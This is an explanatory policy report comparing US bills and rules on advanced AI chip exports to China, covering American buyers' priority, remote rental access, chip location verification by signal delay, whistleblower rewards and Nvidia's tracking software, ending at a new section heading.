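In most chip bills, "country of concern" refers to a list that starts with China. This amendment covers China through its language on arms embargoes, and uses "country of concern" for a country that the director of national intelligence assesses is hosting, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. Djibouti would be an obvious candidate, since China has had a naval base there since 2017, although the United States has one there too.

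The definition seems aimed at countries from which chips or their computing power might reach the Chinese or Russian military. But it is hard to establish whether a country intends to host a base, and the amendment does not require the director to publish a list. An exporter could sign a contract with a data center in a Gulf state without knowing that an intelligence assessment had brought the sale under the priority rule.

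### A sale of 10,000 chips

Suppose an American chipmaker agrees to sell 10,000 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai at $12,000 each. It posts the quantity and price on the portal and waits three weeks. A university asks for 200 chips, a startup for 1,800 and an American cloud company for 5,000.

Together the American buyers want 7,000 chips, and the chipmaker has to serve them before the Shanghai company. They buy on the posted terms, except for quantity, so the university pays $12,000 a chip, the price the Shanghai company negotiated for an order 50 times as large. For small buyers, getting that price could be worth as much as being served first.

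That leaves 3,000 chips, worth $36 million. The chipmaker can apply to export them if it can make the other certifications. The amendment does not specify whether the smaller sale needs a new notice. If the Shanghai company renegotiated the price, the sale would probably need one because the terms would have changed, and the three weeks would start again.

If a fourth American buyer asked for the remaining 3,000, the four requests would cover the whole lot and the Shanghai company would get nothing. BIS's procedures would have to allow requests to be combined like this, so no single American buyer would need to buy all 10,000 chips.

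If the fourth buyer wanted 6,000 instead, American requests would total 13,000, or 3,000 too many. The amendment requires BIS to write procedures for multiple requests but does not rank the buyers, so the university and the startup would have no priority over the cloud company. A chipmaker free to choose might well favor its largest customer, and the buyers the sponsors talk about most could still end up last among the Americans. The 3,000 unmet requests might also count as a backlog, which would stop the chipmaker's next sale to China.

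Suppose no American wants any of the 10,000 chips, but an American customer is still waiting for 500 comparable ones. The chipmaker cannot certify that it has no backlog, so BIS must deny the whole export.

In the fall of 2025 this last case was the most realistic. The main Nvidia chip BIS was then approving for China was the H20. Few Americans had reason to buy it when they could get better chips, so the right of first refusal would have moved few H20s to them. But the backlog certification could have stopped H20 sales altogether, depending on how BIS interpreted "comparable".

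### Which foreign buyers would wait

Several reports said that the bill put Americans ahead of every foreign customer. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* said that allied buyers in Europe and the United Kingdom would have to wait too. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) described priority over "overseas orders", though it later gave the bill's narrower rule. The bill's supporters may have started this reading. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation, described serving American customers before selling chips "abroad". The group's October release, MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, replaced "abroad" with "countries of concern".

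The later wording is right. A German company could buy chips with no new license, notice or waiting period. An Indonesian company's supplier would need a license but would not have to offer the chips to Americans first, unless the director of national intelligence had made a finding about Indonesia. Only sales to places such as China would trigger the full procedure.

Still, the supporters' letter exaggerated in the other direction when it said that the bill placed "no restrictions" on exports to partners and allies. Exports to friendly countries outside the three groups would have required a license. Neuffer (2025), the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, counted more than 140 countries that would newly face controls under the amendment.

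Tom's Hardware also reported that the bill would deny licenses for the most powerful chips. The amendment contains that idea only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that does not bind BIS.

### What changed in the later versions

Moolenaar proposed nearly the same procedure in the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), an amendment to the House defense bill. It defined chips somewhat more broadly and added a clause stating that nothing in the measure weakened existing controls. The Senate wording probably left those controls in place too, because it exempted allies only from the new license requirement. House leaders did not allow a floor vote on Moolenaar's amendment.

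The larger changes came in two standalone bills. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885, also titled the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on October 31. Banks, Warren and four other senators, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, introduced S. 3150, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on November 6.

| | Senate and House amendments | H.R. 5885 | S. 3150 |
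|---|---|---|---|
| New license requirement | Every country outside groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 | Buyers located or headquartered in a country of concern, or with a parent there | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Country of concern | One hosting an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility | Countries in BIS groups D:5 and E, Hong Kong and Macau | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
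| Public notice | Price, quantity and other terms | BIS decides the contents | BIS decides, but cannot require prices or customers' names |
| Backlog | Not defined | Late or unfillable documented orders | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Forecast | No time limit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Exemption for trusted companies | No | Yes | Yes |

The standalone bills replaced the test based on foreign military bases with Country Group D:5, BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries, so an exporter could look up whether the rule applied. The bills also applied based on where the buyer was headquartered, not just where the chips were going. An exporter selling to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia would therefore have had to offer the chips to American buyers first, which the amendments would not have required.

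Many of the other changes address complaints that Neuffer made in September. He argued that the normal time to make a chip might count as a backlog, since companies make many chips to order. The standalone bills count as backlog only documented requests that the seller cannot fill within commercially standard lead times. He also warned that an American could block an export indefinitely just by showing interest. Under the new text, the buyer must take material steps toward the purchase within 15 business days, and BIS must write rules for bids made in bad faith. He objected as well that the controls would reach chips for gaming consoles, and the new text, perhaps in response, excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

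S. 3150 is stricter in one respect. The original capacity certification covered only production of the chip being exported. S. 3150 extends both the certification and the backlog test to any similar chip that relies on a similar production process, infrastructure or supply. This change incorporates the supporters' argument about shared factories and packaging. An American buyer's overdue Blackwell order could then block an H20 sale. The seller would also have to consider what it had told investors, so Nvidia could not easily tell shareholders that it expected shortages while telling BIS that it foresaw none.

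S. 3150 also doesn't say what price an American buyer must offer, whereas the amendment and H.R. 5885 let Americans buy on the terms offered. S. 3150 gives preference to an American who asks for the chips and takes steps to buy them, so a buyer could offer far less than the Chinese customer and still claim first refusal, unless BIS's rules treated such an offer as made in bad faith.

Cloud companies wanted the new exemption, which would let a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own facilities outside countries of concern without the usual licenses. To qualify, it would have to meet security standards, complete yearly audits or attestations, and keep at least half its computing power in the United States, and investors based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it. But S. 3150 seems to waive the wrong rule. It cites section 742.4 of BIS's regulations, while the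 main license requirement for AI chips is in section 742.6, which H.R. 5885 correctly cites.

Baker Botts and Reason both report that the Senate-passed version included one more certification, that foreign buyers will not use the chips to compete with American companies outside the buyers' home market. This certification does not appear in amendment 3714 or in the detailed summary of the Senate-passed section in *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025). It may come from another draft. If the Senate did pass it, it would have come close to banning sales to Chinese companies with customers abroad, such as Alibaba.

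### Would the procedure work?

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) raises the most serious design objection, which is that officials could easily second-guess a company's honest forecast of no backlog. A shortage that was hard to predict can look obvious a year later, and it might result from a problem at a supplier's factory, outside the chipmaker's control.

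S. 3150 partly addresses this concern. It holds the company to what it could reasonably foresee from the information it had, and it penalizes misrepresentation and concealment, so an honest mistake should not be punishable. This protects the company after a sale but does not help much beforehand, when the company has to vouch for a year of supply in a market where a single customer may order hundreds of thousands of chips. A cautious lawyer might advise against signing, and BIS must deny the license if the company does not sign.

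The definition of backlog has a related problem because, as Brookings points out, a company and its regulator may disagree about what lead time is standard. If every buyer waits 12 months, a chipmaker could call 12 months standard and report no backlog, even though the sponsors want to end such long waits. BIS would have to set a standard lead time, and its choice would largely determine whether the law stopped most sales to China or hardly any.

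Brookings also objects that public notices would weaken American chipmakers in negotiations. Chinese buyers would bid less for chips that an American could take from them at the last minute, and foreign competitors could use the published information to win the business. This is a strong point against amendment 3714, because the notice had to include the price. S. 3150 does not require companies to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices, so competitors would learn little more than that a sale was planned. But an American buyer might then not know what it was bidding for. Under every version, a Chinese buyer could still lose a deal at the last minute, though supporters would say that the Chinese buyer should bear that risk.

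*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that licensing paperwork could slow deliveries to both American and foreign customers. Domestic sales need no license, so it is hard to see why they would be slower. For foreign sales, the objection has more force against the amendments, which would have required licenses for many countries uninvolved in the dispute with China. The standalone bills removed that burden.

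For a sale to China, amendment 3714 would make the exporter wait 15 business days, or three weeks, before applying. Under S. 3150, an American could ask for the chips on the last day of that wait and then take another 15 business days to make progress on the purchase, for a total of six weeks. The ordinary review can take 90 days, so the new steps would lengthen the process by roughly a quarter to a half. The delay would annoy buyers, but exporters would probably lose fewer sales than under the backlog test.

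CSIS also calls the bill protectionism, because it would ration chips that the government already considered safe enough to sell to China. The description is fair, and Banks more or less accepts it when he calls the bill "American first". But the sponsors think that American AI companies' access to computing power is itself a security interest, and if chips are scarce, exporting even a harmless one can reduce that access. CSIS also compares the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, but this is less convincing because the GAIN AI Act sets no cap on any country's imports.

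The supporters' best reply is still that a company with plenty of chips has little to fear. The standalone bills made this more persuasive by excluding normal production times. But one overdue order from an American customer would block a sale of any size, and a company with thousands of customers may always have at least one order overdue.

### The supply test in the H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on the H200 requires a certification similar to the one in the GAIN AI Act. The exporter must promise that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and must give the bureau data showing that American supply is sufficient.

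On paper, the H200 rule is in some ways stricter than the bill. Amendment 3714 covered backlogs of the same or a comparable chip. The H200 rule covers delays to any of the company's advanced chips, so a late Blackwell delivery in Texas should hold up an H200 shipment to Shanghai. The rule also applies when the company fills the Chinese order, whereas the bill relied on a certification and a forecast made at the time of the application. However, the rule protects only chips for use in the United States, so an American cloud company buying for its data center in Ireland cannot claim the priority it could have claimed under the bill.

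The rule caps shipments to China and Macau at 50% of shipments to American customers, counting everything shipped since the product's launch. The bill had no such cap. Under the rule, a company must have shipped at least 20,000 chips to American customers before it can export 10,000 to China or Macau. If it had already sent 5,000 to China, it would need 30,000. This limits China's share but does not give any buyer priority, because a company with large American sales can still export many chips during a shortage.

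BIS's rule omits the parts of the bill that American buyers could use themselves: the public notice, portal, waiting period and right of first refusal. A startup whose order is late cannot find out whether chips for China caused the delay, so it depends on BIS to check. BIS promises to routinely verify that certifications are accurate, by any methods it chooses. An applicant that does not certify faces a presumption of denial, whereas the bill would make denial automatic.

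So Commerce adopted part of the idea by regulation. The rule does not mention the GAIN AI Act, but the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) claims that the rule contains the bill's "core principles". The rule also supports an argument that some officials had made against the bill. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reported that they doubted the need for a new law because Commerce already had the necessary power.

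Banks has since pursued the supply test through the AI OVERWATCH Act. According to his office, the version in the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill would require Commerce to certify to Congress, before licensing any of the less advanced AI chips, that the exports would not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity. This would write the test into law and make Commerce, as well as the exporter, responsible for it. His office's summary does not mention a right of first refusal.

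## The case for controlling rented access and tracking exported chips

A sales ban restricts who may buy a chip, but not who uses it afterward or where it ends up. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy Blackwell chips can rent them from a data center in Malaysia, or pay an intermediary to order them under another name and send them to Shenzhen. Supporters of tighter rules think a ban does little while both routes stay open. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Huizenga, who sponsors the House bill on chip tracking, argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast argued that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

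Renting and smuggling require different remedies. A location check would not detect renting, because a rented chip is at its documented location. A buyer may run smuggled chips in its own building, which leaves BIS no cloud provider to regulate.

### Why renting a chip is not clearly an export

ECRA defines an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States, and an in-country transfer as a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Virginia, the server stays in Virginia, and the company sends it data and instructions and receives results over the internet. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2011 that a business providing computing capacity this way does not export the machine. BIS still did not treat cloud services as exports in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security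 Act* (2026).

BIS could argue that it already has authority over some rented access. If a Malaysian data center bought 5,000 chips for its general business and then leased all of them to one Chinese company for three years, BIS could say that the chips had a new end user, which would make the lease an in-country transfer. BIS can also restrict what Americans do to support foreign weapons programs and military intelligence services, even if nothing crosses a border. In May 2025 it warned cloud providers that they might need a license to let a Chinese customer train a model for such purposes. But most Chinese tenants are commercial companies, and a provider fined for serving one could reply that BIS had told the industry for years that cloud services were not exports.

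BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies avoids the problem by regulating the hardware, because shipping the chips is an export or reexport under any reading of the law. But a rule about shipments does much less to control chips that a data center already owns, or a server that never leaves Virginia. BIS could also repeal the rule. In the House debate, Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had taken steps against remote access and complained that Trump had dropped it without a replacement.

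### From the CLOUD AI Act to the McCormick language

The first bill on the subject was the Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence (CLOUD AI) Act. Jeff Jackson, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it in July 2023 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and others. It would have restricted American persons from supporting the remote use of chips in control list entries 3A090 and 4A090 by entities in China or Macau. The bill specified the users and the chips, so BIS would have had little to decide. It would also have been easy to get around, because it would not have covered a cloud company owned and run by Malaysians and might not have covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

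Lawler then proposed a broader bill with less immediate effect. POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* (2024) records that he introduced it on April 29, 2024, and that it went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House passed it. The bill would have added remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate under ECRA, rather than restricting one kind of rental. It died at the end of that Congress. Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2683* (2025), with Moolenaar, Huizenga and Kamlager-Dove among the cosponsors.

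The House passed an amended text in January 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network, from somewhere other than the item's location, if Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This definition is very wide:

- Any foreign person can qualify as the user, including a German university. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who cosponsored the bill, gave a narrower account in the debate, which limited it to people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text that the House passed has no list of countries.
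- The item can be anything under ECRA's jurisdiction, such as a hacking tool or a design program as well as a chip.
- BIS could regulate the provider as well as the user. The provider need not be American, as long as the chip is under US jurisdiction, which advanced Nvidia chips almost always are.

The bill may have one gap. Under ECRA, a company organized under American law is a US person, even if its parent is Chinese. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips through a Delaware subsidiary, and BIS would have to show that staff in China were the real users.

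The definition also covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The wording doesn't specify whether the user or the provider has to be negligent. If it means the provider, cloud companies would have a strong reason to find out who is behind each large customer, because ignorance would be a poor defense against a civil fine. Criminal liability would still require proof of the same state of mind as today.

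Lawler's bill would close a gap in BIS's legal authority over rentals, but it would not itself ban any rental or limit the agency's discretion. BIS could write a strict licensing rule the day after the bill became law, or do nothing for years. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules but would not need their approval. The bill therefore fits oddly with others whose sponsors distrust that discretion. Amo defended it partly as a message to Trump that he "must do more".

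In June 2026, Lawler offered the same measure as an amendment to the House defense bill, according to the U.S. Congress text. The remote access language that negotiators were considering in December came from the Senate and was backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. (Rich McCormick, a Georgia congressman, cosponsored Lawler's bill.) Faisal describes the language as part of the AI OVERWATCH Act and aimed at Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. Negotiators had not published the wording by December 4, so it was still unclear whether it would require BIS to restrict this access or only permit BIS to do so.

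| | Users | Chips | Providers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD AI Act (2023) | Entities in China and Macau | Entries 3A090 and 4A090 | American persons | Restricts access directly |
| Remote Access Security Act (House text, 2026) | Any foreign person whose use Commerce finds a serious risk | Any item under ECRA | American and foreign | Authorizes BIS to regulate |
| BIS rule (November 2026) | Companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | Advanced chips | Data centers, through their suppliers | Requires a license for the hardware |
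| McCormick language (December 2026) | Chinese AI companies | Advanced chips in overseas data centers | Not public | Not public |

If the McCormick language only authorizes regulation, it will mainly protect BIS from lawsuits and let it regulate existing data centers. If it instead extends the AI OVERWATCH Act's license requirement to rentals, BIS would have to refuse Chinese tenants access to Blackwell chips for as long as it had to refuse sales. That would be a far larger change, because Chinese companies that cannot buy Blackwell chips can legally rent them abroad.

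Renting chips carries less risk than selling them in one respect, because a provider can cut off a customer's access but cannot repossess a chip in Shenzhen. Supporters of controls can reply that a Chinese company could spend three months training a model on rented chips in Malaysia, download it, and keep using it after the lease ends.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* on May 8, 2025. Huizenga sponsors the House version. As introduced, the bill would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip before export. It covered exports to all countries, including close allies, because a chip bought in Germany or Japan can still end up in China.

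Anyone with a license or other authorization to export these chips would have had to promptly report to the head of BIS any credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the license application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it or tried to. The bill did not require exporters to look for such information. It would also have let Commerce verify the location and ownership of chips, keep a record of each chip's location and user, and require license holders to supply the data.

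Commerce and the Defense Department would then have had a year to study further features, including protection against tampering, ways to check what kind of computing a chip was doing, and ways to change how a smuggled chip worked, possibly by disabling it. If Commerce found any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years of finishing the study.

A redraft dated July 15, 2025 added alternatives to electronic tracking. Cotton's bill had allowed a "physical security mechanism" without explaining the term. The redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), required that chips be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, so the check no longer had to be in the chip. It also listed acceptable methods, including periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site and certifications by an American company that all its chips were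 accounted for. It doubled the deadline to about a year, removed the studies of workload checks and disabling chips, and added a clause saying that the bill did not direct Commerce to require a kill switch.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026, and Huizenga offered a slightly different one as an amendment to the House defense bill in June. Under the June text posted by Congress, the mechanism must reliably show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" (a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds), but it no longer has to show where the chip is.

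| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Methods | Any mechanism that verifies location | Audits, inventories, attestations, signals to known servers, or another method that Commerce finds reliable |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
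| Reports of suspected diversion | Required from license holders | Left to Commerce's final rule |
| Study of further features | Within one year | Within two years |
| Adding those features | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |
| Chips | All in the listed control entries | Data-center chips only |
| Waiver | None | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

If the amendment became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress its recommended methods by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September, and issue a final rule by the end of December 2027. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that further features might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, read the March text closely and quotes its reporting clause, under which the final rule "includes"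 a duty to report. The June amendment changes "includes" to "may include".

The reporting clause is stricter than Cotton's in another way. His bill required a report when an exporter had evidence that something was wrong. Under the 2026 text, Commerce could require a report to BIS whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to China, after a reasonable time for repairs. That would include chips that had simply stopped responding.

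The alternative methods vary a good deal in quality. An attestation must come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries must also keep continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal. This would suit Microsoft's own data centers in Malaysia, which have guards, inventory systems and a parent company within reach of American courts. An inventory at a small foreign reseller is much weaker. Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would let a dishonest owner prepare by moving incriminating items off-site or, presumably, borrowing chips to fill empty racks. Commerce could fix this by requiring random visits, since the bill sets only a minimum.

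Faisal reports that the December package would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators kept the choice between the two. Warren described the idea more simply at a Senate Banking hearing on December 3, saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Under the June text, a chip might leave untagged if its owner arranged suitable audits.

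### How signal delay shows where a chip is

The bill's electronic method relies on no signal travelling faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a key that only it holds and sends it back. Because the number is random, no one can prepare the answer in advance. The server checks the signature, which proves that the right chip answered, and measures how long the round trip took.

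Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The round trip includes the distance twice, so:

Maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets its reply in 2 milliseconds. Signals in fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways, so the chip can be at most (2 / 2) × 200 = 200 kilometers away. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. If a smuggler had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the reply would take at least 2 × 2,600 / 200 = 26 milliseconds. Radio signals are about 50% faster than signals in fiber, which would raise the 200-kilometer limit to 300 kilometers and still rule out mainland China.

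A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers of the server, which includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip may have moved, or the data center's connection may be congested. BIS would have to repeat the test, use other servers or send an inspector. Using more servers helps because each reply sets a maximum distance from that server, and the chip has to be within all of those distances.

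Confirming a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out China on its own only if the chip replied within about 1.4 milliseconds. Routers and indirect cables can easily add that much delay. A server closer to the data center would help, and BIS could require inspections for sites near the border, since the amendment lets the method vary by region.

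The method differs from GPS, in which a receiver works out its own position from satellite signals. AI chips have no GPS receiver, satellite signals are weak inside buildings, and a smuggler can broadcast false ones. Measuring delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Export enforcement usually only needs to know which country a chip is in.

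The location check reports a chip's rough position but does not shut the chip off. A kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside an approved area. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require either one, or any physical change to the hardware. But it also does not clearly forbid Commerce from imposing such requirements under its other powers, which the text expressly preserves. Foreign customers might find a flat prohibition more reassuring.

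Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five categories of methods for locating chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory management tools, and electronic geolocation. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise. The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and the signal-delay check met all four criteria. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections did not catch more diverted chips per dollar than the delay check in any of them.

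This finding weakens the case for the inventory option. An inventory that an inspector takes in person counts as a physical inspection, which is sound but expensive. Software that lets owners report their own stock is not secure, because a smuggler can edit the records. If the final text allows "inventory monitoring" without saying which kind, whether smugglers are caught under the law will depend largely on Commerce's regulations. CSET objects to weak alternatives rather than to choice itself, since it would at first let companies choose among methods that pass its tests.

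### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act takes an older approach, which is to pay whistleblowers. Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. BIS would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines it collected because of their information, provide a secure way to report, and protect them from retaliation. The Securities and Exchange Commission runs a similar program for financial fraud.

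The rewards could be large because ECRA allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. A smuggled shipment worth $50 million could bring a fine of up to $100 million, and a fine of that size would earn the whistleblower $10 million to $30 million. A warehouse manager in Singapore who noticed servers leaving under false labels would have a good reason to report it to BIS.

Informants can identify the people involved, the shell companies they used and the real customer, which a location check cannot do. They also require no change to the chips. But the reward depends on BIS collecting the fine. A Hong Kong shell company with no money will never pay one, so its employees would gain little by reporting it. The program would work better against American server makers and large distributors, which have assets that BIS can reach and much to lose if they ignore warning signs.

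### Security flaws and privacy

The most technical objection is that a tracking system could make chips easier to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns of cascading effects that would also reach allies who rely on American technology. The chip would probably sign its replies in its trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects data even from the owner of the computer. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that giving this area a path to the network defeats its purpose. It also warns that attackers could flood the landmark servers with traffic or manipulate the delays. CSET thinks a global system would need between 39 and 500 of these servers.

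Delays are a less serious problem than they seem, because an attacker can slow a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Interference can make a chip that is where it should be look as if it might be far away, but it does not make a smuggled chip look near. The harm would be false alarms, which could still be expensive because someone has to investigate them, and a foreign government could create thousands at once.

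The worry about the sealed area is stronger. These areas already sign messages to prove a chip's identity, so having one respond to outside requests is not new. But new code can contain new flaws, and a flaw there could expose the data of banks or hospitals that had nothing to do with smuggling. CSET compared three places to put the signing function. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Hardware is the most secure but cannot help with chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware, the built-in code that runs a device, as a compromise, though R Street calls it the least bad of the three.

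A stolen key would help a smuggler most, because a small computer left in Johor could use it to respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. This is the strongest reason to combine location signals with occasional inspections, as CSET suggests.

The bill's protection for chip cybersecurity has become weaker. The July 2025 draft did not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The wording in the June 2026 amendment is "meaningfully undermine", which allows some added risk and leaves Commerce to decide how much.

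The privacy objection is easier to answer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the check would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not which models it trains or what data it handles. Chip operators already record more sensitive information, including power use and temperature. This argument is persuasive only for the delay check, because Commerce could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. Such a register would show who has how much computing power, which would interest competitors and spies. The amendment requires Commerce to propose ways of handling national privacy laws and to prioritize confidentiality when it considers further features.

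Checking a chip's location can help against smuggling, where the location is the violation, but it doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. Some critics therefore think location is the wrong thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary tied to China. A location check would report the same place in both cases, which is why the sponsors of tracking also want rules on remote access.

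### The cost, and the customers who might leave

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need 10 more employees at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million from 2026 through 2031. This is very little for a program that might oversee millions of chips in dozens of countries. It would probably not pay for many inspections, so companies would do most of the checking.

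The same estimate puts the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for an expensive one. Supporters could easily read too much into that figure, which covers only what businesses that do not need a license would spend to give Commerce information. It leaves out what Nvidia would spend on firmware and servers and what its customers would spend on audits, because companies have no right to an export license and budget law therefore does not count a license's conditions as a mandate. IAPS judged that a software-only delay check would be feasible and relatively cheap in the near future.

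Foreign customers might object more to the principle of built-in controls than to their price. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. The episode shows that a rival government can use even a proposal as an argument for buying Chinese chips, and Huawei's salespeople may make the same argument to officials in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. But Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so the episode does not prove that the bill would drive buyers away.

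Supporters reply that tracking would let the United States export more. Senator Tom Cotton made this argument in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without location checks, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which send customers to Chinese suppliers, and generous exports that smugglers exploit. A Malaysian company that could prove where its chips were might get a license sooner. But the amendment would require the checks without guaranteeing easier exports. Commerce would only have to send Congress any recommendations it has for more flexible controls.

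The waiver guards against serious commercial damage. Commerce could suspend the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if the department's other powers had failed to deal with foreign chips that lacked such checks. It would first have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. Chipmakers would probably start gathering evidence for that analysis as soon as the law passed.

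### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Whether tracking works was in dispute until late 2026. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in November Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, claimed Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

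Nvidia's own actions then made his account much easier to believe. On November 30, the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as neoclouds, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The free software combines data from the servers with signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to the sites, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

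It is hard to keep calling location checks infeasible when Nvidia, the largest seller, requires them of its customers. The announcement also weakens the claim that foreign buyers will not accept them, although it is too early to know how many will object. Opponents can still ask why Congress should legislate what Nvidia is already doing.

One answer is that the requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler can avoid it by posing as a university or a manufacturer, or by buying through a server reseller. The 100,000 chips are also few compared with the 879,000 that BIS approved for China alone in six months. A contract binds only the customer who signs it, and Nvidia can change its terms when political pressure eases. Nvidia announced the policy three days before Jensen Huang, by then back as chief executive, had to answer senators' questions about smuggling. AMD and other chipmakers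 have no such obligation.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to trust its buyers. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Southeast Asia, was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating after new press reports (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for a partnership with the government. A law could fill the gaps left by Nvidia's software by applying the same duty to every chip designer and letting BIS demand the results.

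## The case for executive discretion and easier exports

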